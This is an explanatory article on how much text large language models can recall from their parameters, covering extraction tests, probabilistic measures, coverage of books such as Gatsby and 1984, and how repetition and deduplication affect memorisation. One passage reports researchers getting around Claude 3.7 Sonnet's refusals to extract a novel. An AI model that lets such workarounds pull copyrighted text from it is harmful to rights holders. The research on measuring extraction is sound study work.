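# What large language models can recall from their parameters: book endings, famous texts and little-known web pages

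## What it means to recall a text from parameters

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It stores what it learned from its training text in a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than in a library of documents. These numbers stay fixed once training ends. Recalling a text from parameters means producing it from those numbers alone, with no search tool, uploaded file or copy of the text in the prompt.

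This kind of recall is very uneven. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released for anyone to download, wrote out nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening few words. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reported in *Extracting books from production language models* that they got almost all of *The Great Gatsby* out of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in tests in August and September 2025.

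Models rarely reproduce long passages from ordinary web pages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a paper on a large collection of Portuguese web pages, describes a test in which models were given the first half of a document and asked to continue it. In more than 99 per cent of cases, the continuation matched the original text for six words or fewer, and common phrases can produce a match that short.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, ran a similar test on three models whose complete training data is public. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens (word-pieces, about 37 words' worth) of documents from that data. Only 0.14 to 0.52 per cent of the continuations were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document from start to finish. This criterion is strict, because a continuation could run to 256 tokens and a single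 wrong word would rule it out. The longest run of text that a continuation shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens, compared with 13 to 18 when the prompts were ordinary sentences from outside the training data. These models have 7 or 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models. They are probably still a better guide to the recall of a personal blog post than results for Harry Potter are, because such a post has much more in common with these documents.

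### How training turns a passage into probabilities

Models read and write text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). A separate step then picks a token, either by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random, weighted by probability. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

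The parameters start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) works through a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England, I suppose". At every position in the passage, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token Jane Austen wrote, then adjusts the parameters to make her token slightly more probable there. For example, "people" becomes slightly more probable after "There are few". The program then moves to other texts, perhaps one that begins "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and makes "sights" slightly more probable after the same three words.

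After three words, the model could plausibly continue with either of the two books. A dozen words later, Austen's exact continuation is by far the more likely, because hardly any other text shares her opening and little in the training data favors different wording. The same training that teaches a model general English can therefore make one passage close to certain if the model sees it often enough.

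A test cited by the U.S. Copyright Office measured recall in Meta's Llama 3 using Noam Chomsky's deliberately meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20 per cent, and each word after that got more than 90 per cent. Sensible prose never puts these words in this order, so the model almost certainly learned these probabilities from copies of the sentence. Multiplied together, they mean that the model would complete the sentence between 14 and 20 per cent of the time from the prompt "Colorless", and more than 72 per cent of the time from "Colorless green".

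Long exact recall is rare because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Cooper and colleagues point out in their study of books that if a model gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of 50 correct tokens in a row is only about 0.5 per cent. To recall a whole page exactly, a model needs to be nearly certain of almost every token.

Training only on next-token prediction, across an enormous body of text, produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. Developers then turn it into a chat model by training it further, on far less data, to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Even when both models have stored the same passage, they can respond to it quite differently. Given a paragraph from a novel, a base model continues it, while a chat model may summarise it, discuss it or decline. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues tested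 only base models.

### Why a chat product with search can hide the difference

A chat product combines a model with an interface, content filters and often a search tool. In an example from the U.S. Copyright Office, a user asks Claude which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. The model can write search queries, which the system sends to a search engine. The system then fetches the full text of the top results and adds it to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model is then working from text in its prompt, as it would with an uploaded file or a pasted chapter. If it perfectly quotes a little-known blog post that the search engine found, the quotation doesn't show whether the model could recall the post from its parameters.

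The answer can read the same in both cases. In *What six AI models do and don't know about me*, Bownds (2026), a retired biologist who has blogged since 2006, asked several chat products about himself. All of them got the outline of his career right. DeepSeek also listed a book he never wrote, with a title and a year. ChatGPT gave his correct birth date, birthplace and degrees, and Bownds took this for recall from training.

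The birth date may have come from the models' parameters. But his precaution for some of the products was a private browsing session, which does not turn off a product's search tool. Without a record that no search ran, the product could have just read the date on a web page. He also asked for facts rather than sentences from his blog, which are much harder to reproduce.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

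Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction occurs when a user sets out to make the model output such a copy and succeeds. Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation implies memorisation, but a model may never output text it has memorised. Memorisation happens during training, while regurgitation and extraction happen when somebody runs the model.

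Models can also reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. Barmina and colleagues prompted their models with everyday sentences that do not occur in the training data, and at most 0.03 per cent of the outputs were full matches of 50 tokens or more. In three of four pairings of model and training collection, models given no prompt roughly matched or exceeded the amount of training text they reproduced from document openings. Most of the text reproduced without a prompt was duplicated software licences, code and templates.

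Sources disagree about whether any of this means that a model contains its training text. OpenAI states in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that models do not store copies of their training data, and that training only adjusts parameters to reflect patterns. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that patterns can be very abstract or very specific, and that the most specific patterns are the text itself.

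After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over near-exact copies of its articles in GPT-4's output, the economist Tyler Cowen offered a sharper objection, which Cooper and Grimmelmann quote. He argued that if you measured a toothpick precisely enough and converted its length into letters, you could read the day's lead article from it. On this view, the copied text comes entirely from the prompt.

The joke fails because instructions for finding an article in a toothpick would have to be about as long as the article. Llama 3.1 70B produced a novel from a prompt of a few words, and the rest of the novel was not in the prompt. OpenAI is right that there is no file inside the model to open. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes memorised text as an imprint on the weights, strong enough that the model may be able to produce the text again. Extracting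 the text makes the imprint observable.

### Exact wording, near-exact wording and gist

*The Great Gatsby* ends with the sentence "So we beat on, boats against the current, borne back ceaselessly into the past." A model that writes this sentence exactly has recalled it verbatim. If it writes "carried back" instead of "borne back", the recall is near-verbatim: any reader would recognise the line, but it would fail an exact-match test. A model has recalled the gist if it reports that the narrator, Nick Carraway, closes by reflecting on how people strain towards the future while the past keeps pulling them back. It could have learned that from study guides, even if the novel was never in its training data.

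A single famous sentence is an easy test, though. The last line of *The Great Gatsby* is widely quoted, including on Fitzgerald's gravestone, so a model can recall it without being able to recall the rest of the last page. Researchers usually require more than one sentence. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reserves the term "verbatim memorization" for long sequences that match the training data exactly.

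The tester decides how close a near-verbatim match must be, and that choice can reverse a result. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show this in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, using another passage from *Gatsby* and an older Meta model, Llama 1 13B. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3 per cent. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different version, which had a probability of 14.8 per cent, and another close variant had 6.7 per cent. A tester who checked only the greedy output and required an exact match would record a failure, even though the model produces one of these three versions in more than a third of samples.

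A model can also begin an answer with a text's exact words and then reproduce only the gist. The blogger osyuksel, in *Reconstructing Moby-Dick with large language models*, gave several OpenAI models three paragraphs of the novel and asked for the next one. GPT-4o mini began one paragraph correctly, with "I considered the matter a moment, and then", but the wording diverged after that. Its continuation was still set in an inn with beds, but the narrator went down a narrow passage to a large room full of sleepers, instead of upstairs to a small, cold room with one enormous bed as in Herman Melville's text.

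### What has to hold for recall to succeed

A model can write out a text from its parameters only if the text was in its training data, training stored it in a recoverable form, and the prompt and the model's later training allow the model to output it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

A public page is in a model's training data only if the developer collected it before the training cutoff and kept it through filtering. For exact recall, the data also has to include the text itself, since reviews and summaries can supply only the gist and the lines they quote.

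Even when a model has trained on a text, it does not necessarily store it. AMALIA, one of the models in *Fine PT-PT Web*, had trained on the Portuguese pages, but it reproduced about as little of them as EuroLLM, the model its developers had started from. Training texts do leave some trace. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues that relies on a correlation between the probabilities a model assigns to its training texts and the order in which it trained on them. But a correlation across many texts does not show that anyone can retrieve a particular sentence from the model.

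To recall a stored text, a model needs a cue that leads to it, such as the extra word in the case of Chomsky's sentence. A chat model must also comply with the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused when Ahmed and colleagues simply asked it to continue a book, and it produced nearly all of *Gatsby* only after they got around its refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the simple request.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. In the *Moby-Dick* test, GPT-5 nano replied that it couldn't provide the exact paragraph and offered a summary, although the instructions stated that the book was in the public domain. A model could give that reply because it was trained to avoid long quotations or because its parameters do not hold the paragraph.

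## How recall is measured and told apart from chance

Most researchers who measure memorisation test base models to avoid refusals. They give the model part of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the original words.

### The 50-token test

The most common version of this test, discoverable extraction, uses passages of 100 tokens, or about 75 words. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) as a prompt. The model continues by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at each step, until it has written 50 more. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 match the true continuation (the suffix).

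By convention, researchers tend to accept an output as evidence of extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, according to *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026). The prefix, which is the text used as a prompt, can be longer. For *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), researchers drew 100,000 random sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of training text. They prompted models with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether the models could supply the rest.

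Models reproduced more of their training text when given longer prompts. But longer prompts also helped GPT-2, an older model that had not trained on the Pile. It was nearly twice as accurate with 950 tokens of prompt as with 50. GPT-2's training data may have included some of the same text, but a longer prompt makes almost any text easier to predict, so a correct continuation can be partly good guessing rather than recall.

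Greedy decoding has the opposite problem and can miss text that the model has memorised. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, a research model trained on the Pile. The model's top choice was correct for the first 36 tokens of the suffix. At the 37th, the correct token was its second choice, so greedy decoding took a different one and the text drifted away from the original. If the model had been given the correct token there, its top choice would have been correct for every remaining token.

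The researchers then had the model draw each token at random from its 40 most probable, weighted by probability, which is closer to how people use these models. It had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole suffix this way. The standard test counts this passage as a failure, but a user who tried six or seven times would probably have got it.

### Replacing yes or no with a probability

Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring that chance directly, a method known as probabilistic extraction. For a passage z, they define p_z as the probability that the model, given the prefix, produces exactly the true suffix. With 50 tokens in each half, it is a product of 50 numbers:

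p_z = P(token 51 | tokens 1 to 50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1 to 51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1 to 99)

The probability that a model produces a whole suffix correctly is the product of its probabilities for each correct token, given that everything before that token is correct. If each of these is 90 per cent, the probability of producing a 50-token suffix is about 0.5 per cent.

In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p_z was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in a thousand attempts. For a passage of 50 tokens, this requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token (a geometric mean, since 0.871 to the power of 50 is about 0.001). In their later work on near-verbatim recall, they calculated that at most three of the 50 tokens can have a probability as low as 10 per cent, and then only if all the others have a probability of 100 per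 cent. The true text can differ from the model's top choice at no more than nine positions.

It is easy to convert p_z into a number of attempts. The chance of missing the passage n times in a row is (1 − p_z) to the power of n. To see it at least once with probability p, a user therefore needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

attempts. For a 95 per cent chance of success, that comes to 17 attempts for the Pythia passage and about 3,000 for a passage right at the 0.1 per cent threshold. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed with it.

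The tester can measure even a one-in-a-thousand chance without having the model generate any text. When a model processes a passage, it computes probabilities for the next token at every position at once, as it does in training. It has to go one token at a time only when it is writing, because each new token depends on the one it has just chosen. Since the tester already has the true suffix, they can run all 100 tokens through the model in a single pass, look up the probability of each correct token in the second half, and multiply these 50 probabilities together. (In practice, the software adds their logarithms, because the product can become too small for a computer to store accurately.) This method, called teacher forcing, is faster than having the model write even one continuation.

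The method requires access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can get these by running an open-weight model, such as Llama, on their own hardware. Companies that sell access to chat models generally provide only the text, or probabilities for a few tokens, so researchers need a different measure for those models.

### Why an average says little about a particular book

Developers and researchers usually report an extraction rate, which is the share of randomly chosen passages that a model reproduces. Cooper and colleagues calculated this rate for Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train Llama. In each run, they drew ten passages from each of 4,000 randomly chosen books. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate of the 13 models they tested, at about 0.6 per cent.

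That figure can hide large differences between books. It makes memorisation look like a rare glitch, as defendants in copyright cases have described it, but the same model has memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, except for the editor's foreword and appendix in the Books3 copy. If a model had stored one book in every 200 completely and nothing from the rest, random passages would give a rate of 0.5 per cent, which would be badly wrong for every book in the collection.

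Cooper and colleagues measure recall of each book by sliding a 100-token window through it. They compute p_z for the first window, move ten characters forward, and repeat this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which makes roughly 27,000 windows. They chose heavily overlapping windows because outsiders rarely know how a developer cut up a book for training, and because a sentence may be recoverable from one starting point but not from another a few words away. Each window takes little compute, but there were so many across the study's 200 books and 14 models that it used 394 days of GPU time.

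The summary figure is extraction coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one suffix with a p_z above a chosen threshold. Coverage depends heavily on that threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B and *1984*, it is nearly complete at a threshold of 0.1 per cent and falls to 54 per cent at a threshold of 25 per cent, where a user would need about four attempts per passage.

Even complete coverage doesn't mean a model can recite a book from start to finish. In every window, the tester supplies 50 tokens of the real text, and the model only has to produce the next 50. For the last sentences of a novel, the prompt is the text just before them. Recalling an ending this way is much easier than reaching it from page one, or from a request such as "how does the book end, word for word?"

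### Ruling out good guesses

A model could also give a passage a high probability because the passage is easy to predict. Researchers can check for this by running the same test on similar text that the model did not train on.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately trivial test to show that a model can reproduce training text without having memorised it. The researchers gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, passages of Wikipedia and told it to repeat them word for word. It repeated exactly 70.1 per cent of the passages from its training data and 70.6 per cent of passages from after its training cutoff. The model was copying from the prompt, so its success with the training passages was no evidence of memorisation.

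One test for memorisation can be passed by sentences that the model could not have seen in training. In this test, a computer searches for a string of tokens that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and the sentence counts as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. Llama 2 13B passed for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". It also passed for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, after the model's training cutoff. The prompt for Brunson's remark included several of the words he used. Llama may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but passing this test doesn't show that it did.

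Short matches are unreliable evidence of recall, even with ordinary prompts. Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 passages from entries dated after its cutoff. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent came from a single match, in a passage that turned out to contain text from the training data.

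In the study of books, Cooper and colleagues ran two sets of these checks, known as negative controls. One used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers deliberately left whole copyrighted books out of its training data. Phi 4 still produced some passages from such books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it produced the copyright notice, a list of page numbers, and quotations from a Malcolm X speech, the King James Bible and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. The researchers searched online for every passage they had extracted from Phi 4 and found each one in multiple places. The model had probably memorised them from other sources, so they are better described as real recall than as false alarms.

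The other set used three novels and a memoir published in 2025, after the release of all 14 models in the study. Again, the only passages above the threshold were boilerplate and quotations from older sources. The memoir, Sarah Wynn-Williams's *Careless People*, takes its title from a sentence in *The Great Gatsby* and quotes that sentence at the front. Llama 3.1 70B gave that passage a probability of 2.8 per cent. The models also reproduced Facebook posts by Mark Zuckerberg that the book quotes and news sites had widely copied.

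Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* yielded about 62,000 windows. Apart from the copyright notice, the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any of them was around 10⁻¹⁴ per cent, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. The novel's coverage stayed at zero even when Cooper and colleagues increased the prefix to 800 tokens. For most books in Llama's training data, coverage rose with the length of the prefix and then began to level off. This is further evidence against Tyler Cowen's toothpick argument, which implies that a long enough prompt could draw any text out of any model.

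### Why the results are lower bounds

The threshold is so far above the control results that Cooper and colleagues almost certainly undercounted memorised passages. Many passages with a p_z below 0.1 per cent are still far more probable than anything in a new novel. They accepted the undercount because they would rather miss real cases of memorisation than report false ones.

The test also uses only one kind of prompt, the text that comes just before the passage, and a different cue might work better. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 correctly completed the first 25 digits of pi when given "3.14159", and the first 824 when given "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159". A tester who tried only the shorter prompt would have missed most of the digits stored in the model's parameters.

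In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a separate one for each book. They paired four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors. For example, they compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a novel in the same series published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. They removed quotations of older work from the newer book, including lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and set the threshold at the highest probability among the remaining passages. Any passage in the older book above that threshold was too probable to be just a good guess at the author's style.

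For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, far below 0.1 per cent (10⁻³). By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* but essentially none of *Killer Instinct*, another of the four books, in which only one passage exceeded the threshold.

Users will never see most of that 68.5 per cent. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* drops to 12.3 per cent. This lower figure is a better guide to whether the model can recite a page, although few users would make that many attempts. The 68.5 per cent figure matters for legal arguments about whether the model contains a copy of the book.

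### How much an exact-match test misses

The coverage figures so far count only suffixes in which every token is correct. Cooper and colleagues also measured how much more they found when they allowed up to five edits in a 50-token suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The number of edits needed to turn one text into another is called the Levenshtein distance.

A single pass through the model is not enough when close matches count as well as exact ones, because there are too many possible texts to test. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing one or two tokens in a 50-token suffix gives more than a trillion variants. The tester could instead sample random continuations from the model and count the close matches, but a reliable estimate near the 0.1 per cent threshold would take about 100,000 samples per passage.

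Decoding-constrained beam search relies on the fact that the likely variants of a memorised passage stay close to the model's top choices. The program starts from the prefix and extends it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens. It keeps the 20 most probable partial texts, extends each in 40 ways, and again keeps the best 20. After 50 steps, it adds up the probabilities of all the finished texts within five edits of the original. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The total is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a close variant, because the program may have discarded some variants along the way.

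The *Gatsby* passage discussed earlier, which Llama 1 13B reproduced in three slightly different versions, is the one about "careless people". Together, the variants that the search found have a probability of at least 71.6 per cent, about five times that of the exact wording. The model therefore produces a recognisable copy of the passage more often than not, but usually gets some detail wrong.

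The researchers also ran all four combinations of test on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data:

| How the test decides | Exact match only | Up to five edits allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The single greedy continuation must match | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Matching continuations must have a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most lenient test identifies over four times as many recalled passages as the strictest. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the difference, because the rates for 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the training cutoff stayed near zero on every test.

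Allowing edits can have a larger effect for a famous book. In *The Great Gatsby*, it added 1,606 passages to those that Llama 2 70B could reproduce exactly with a probability of at least 0.1 per cent. For 1,289 of the added passages, the probability of the exact wording was zero. The differences were often trivial. One version with a probability of 77.7 per cent had a space after a dash where the test copy had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel. If so, the result of an exact-match test depends partly on which edition the tester uses.

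### Scoring long outputs from chat models

Ahmed and colleagues needed a different measure for Claude, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Grok because they could see only the text these models wrote, not the probabilities behind it. That text could be as long as a novel, and a model cannot be expected to reproduce tens of thousands of words exactly, or even with at most five edits. The researchers therefore devised near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, the share of a book's words that a model reproduces in order, in long and nearly exact blocks.

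A program first finds the longest run of words shared by the book and the model's output, then searches for more shared runs in the text before and after it. Next, it merges runs separated by no more than two words and drops any that are still shorter than 20 words. It then merges again across gaps of up to ten words and drops everything shorter than 100 words. Each merge also requires the gaps in the two texts to be of similar length. Finally, the program adds up the matching words in the remaining blocks and divides the total by the length of the book.

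Suppose a model tries to recite a 1,000-word story. It gets the first 120 words right, changes one word, and gets the next 60 right. It then replaces six words with six of its own and continues correctly for another 40. After that it paraphrases for several hundred words, apart from one 30-word sentence that it gets right. Finally, it reproduces the story's last 80-word paragraph exactly.

The first merge joins the runs of 120 and 60 words, and the second adds the run of 40. This makes a block of 220 matching words, because the changed words aren't counted. The 30-word sentence and the final paragraph are too far from other matches to merge and too short to be kept on their own. The story's nv-recall is 220 out of 1,000, or 22 per cent, although the model reproduced 330 words in runs of 30 or more.

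These rules are strict because the researchers did not know what the four models had trained on, so a match had to be long enough to rule out coincidence. A 100-word block is more than twice as long as a standard 50-token suffix, which is roughly 38 words. The rules also exclude imitation. When GPT-4.1 tried to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees, tall and gaunt", where George R. R. Martin wrote "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood". It kept the scene's characters and events, but its nv-recall for the book was zero.

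As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested the four models on Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, published in July 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. None of them could complete even its opening lines, so the researchers did not test the book further.

Because nv-recall is a share of the whole book, a low score can still represent a lot of text. Grok 3 scored 1.3 per cent on *A Game of Thrones*, which was about 3,700 words. The score also doesn't show which parts of a book a model reproduced. In the invented story, the model recited the 80-word ending perfectly, but this added nothing to its score.

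## How repetition and model size decide what is memorised

Much of the research on why models memorise some passages and not others builds on the 2022 study *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. Passages with hundreds of copies are so rare in the Pile that a random sample of 50,000 would contain almost none of them, so the researchers added a second sample to study repetition. They grouped its passages by number of copies, with one group for passages that occur six to eight times in the Pile, another for those that occur 724 to 861 times, and so on. Each group had 1,000 passages at each of ten lengths. The researchers then tested whether GPT-Neo, a family of four open models from the research group EleutherAI with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, could supply the last 50 tokens of each passage.

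### The scaling relations

The share of passages that the models completed rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the number of copies of the passage in the training data and the length of the prompt. So going from 10 copies to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages, or just under 6 points more for each doubling. The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent from a 450-token prompt.

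These percentages are high because the sample contains a lot of repeated text. In the random sample, with 950-token prompts, the largest model completed 7 per cent of passages and the smallest 4 per cent.

To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers ran the same test on GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6 per cent of the passages in the grouped sample, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Larger versions of GPT-2 did hardly better than smaller ones, and the passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of the improvement with size in GPT-Neo must therefore come from memorisation.

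The researchers repeated the work on other families of models. Larger models again memorised more than smaller ones in the same family, but the number of copies had a less consistent effect. Google's T5 models learn by filling gaps in a text rather than by continuing it. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters filled every gap correctly in only 3.5 per cent of sequences with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size completed 53.6 per cent. T5 also did better on sequences with 138 to 158 copies than on those with 159 to 196, because the sequences with fewer copies were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict.

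Surprisingly, the 66-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile, but its developers had removed duplicates and added other sources. This careful preparation could explain the result, or a slight change in the data's contents could have changed which passages the model memorised. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to OPT's training data.

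### Deduplication and the copies it misses

If repetition causes memorisation, removing repeated text should reduce it. Katherine Lee and colleagues tested this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), using three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The first was trained on C4, a large collection of English web pages, the second on C4 with near-duplicate documents removed, and the third on C4 with repeated strings of 50 tokens removed. Both kinds of deduplication made memorisation less likely. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel recommended deduplication in 2022 to protect privacy.

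*Quantifying Memorization* reports another test of the same three models. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained without repeated strings reproduced 1.2 per cent, while the model trained on the full collection reproduced 3.6 per cent. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication made no difference. The researchers suspect that no deduplication program can catch every copy in hundreds of gigabytes of text. A passage that starts with 400 copies can lose most of them and still have many left.

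Many of the surviving copies are slightly altered versions of the same text. To measure how much such versions contribute, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and continued the training of four small models on data that included them. They then checked how reliably the models' probabilities revealed which passages the data had included. By comparing altered copies with exact ones, they could express each altered copy as a fraction of an exact copy:

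| How the copy differs from the original | Worth, in exact copies |
| --- | --- |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore do more than one exact copy. Paraphrases do much less, and the most effective ones kept the most wording from the original. Whether the replacement tokens made sense also made little difference. With ten tokens replaced, sensible substitutes gave a value of 0.65 and random ones 0.54. These results suggest that exact recall depends mainly on shared wording and only a little on shared meaning.

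The models in these tests had only about 1 to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, increasingly act like exact copies during training. This finding is about what a model learns from each text, though, and a model can learn the same facts from two texts without being able to recite either.

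Near-copies are also very common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training collection of 627 billion tokens from which its developers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies. From a scan of 5 per cent of the collection, they estimated that each passage had, on average, about 4,000 more copies within 14 edits of the original, and over 20,000 more within 50 edits. Some near-copies came from Wikipedia entries on French communes, which follow a template and change only the name and a few details. Removing every repeated string of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each passage.

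This complicates the 2022 results, which counted only exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), an earlier version of the work, Shilov and colleagues examined repeated passages from the Pile. Almost 30 per cent had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed, and 10 per cent had as many near-copies as exact ones, so an exact count would show only about half of their real repetition.

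This probably helps models memorise famous books more than most other texts. Copies of a novel online can differ in spelling, punctuation or line breaks, so an exact-match filter is more likely to miss them, but they still reinforce the model's memory of the same text. A personal blog post usually has few copies of any kind.

### Inserting text on purpose

Studies of existing models can't fully separate the effect of repetition from other causes of memorisation, because heavily repeated text is often also easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training their own models and randomising how often each passage appeared. They inserted made-up biographies, excerpts from books and Wikipedia, and other texts into the training data, mostly 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each. They first removed 7,540 documents that already contained matching text, so they knew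 almost exactly how many copies of each passage the models were trained on. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

Given the same number of copies of the inserted text, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised it less well than those trained on 100 billion. Memorisation therefore depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the training data. Larger models also needed fewer copies than smaller ones to memorise the text.

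Wei and colleagues expected models to memorise passages from popular books more easily than those from obscure ones, because other pages in the training data would discuss the popular books. When they inserted equal numbers of copies, the smaller model showed no noticeable difference and the larger one showed only a slight advantage for popular books. Fame therefore seems to help exact recall mainly because famous texts are copied more often. However, the experiment used short passages, and a model with far more than 8 billion parameters might gain more from other pages' discussion of a book.

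The number of copies needed also depends on how recall is tested. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to raise the probability that an 8-billion-parameter model gave to the text, but a difference in exact recall appeared only at 16 copies. Barmina and colleagues likewise found that models with public training data gave the exact continuation for under 1 per cent of passages that occurred only once in that data.

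Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. Given only a person's name and asked for other details, this model did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many repeats. Varied retellings seem to make a fact easier to retrieve from a new question, although they are a poor way to teach a model particular sentences. This may partly explain why models know the plots of many books that they cannot quote.

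### When storage happens and how it fades

Timing matters as well as repetition. Wei and colleagues trained six models, each with 1 billion parameters, on data that included the inserted texts during only part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, although saved versions from earlier in training showed that it had learned them and then lost them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the same copies were spread over the whole of training.

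*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of loss in tiny four-layer models. The researchers planted altered sequences in the training data, and the models learned to reproduce between 13 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the type. After further training on the data without the planted sequences, recall fell to zero in three of the four settings and to about 5 per cent in the fourth.

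Early in training, models start to learn most of the passages they will eventually be able to recite. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed 128 sequences through the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The finished model had memorised half of these sequences but not the other half, which had similar numbers of copies. After 1,000 training steps, less than 1 per cent of the total, Pythia 1B was already better at predicting the memorised half. By step 10,000, its top choice was correct for more than 80 per cent of the tokens in that half, almost double the share for the other half. Exact recall of whole sequences came later.

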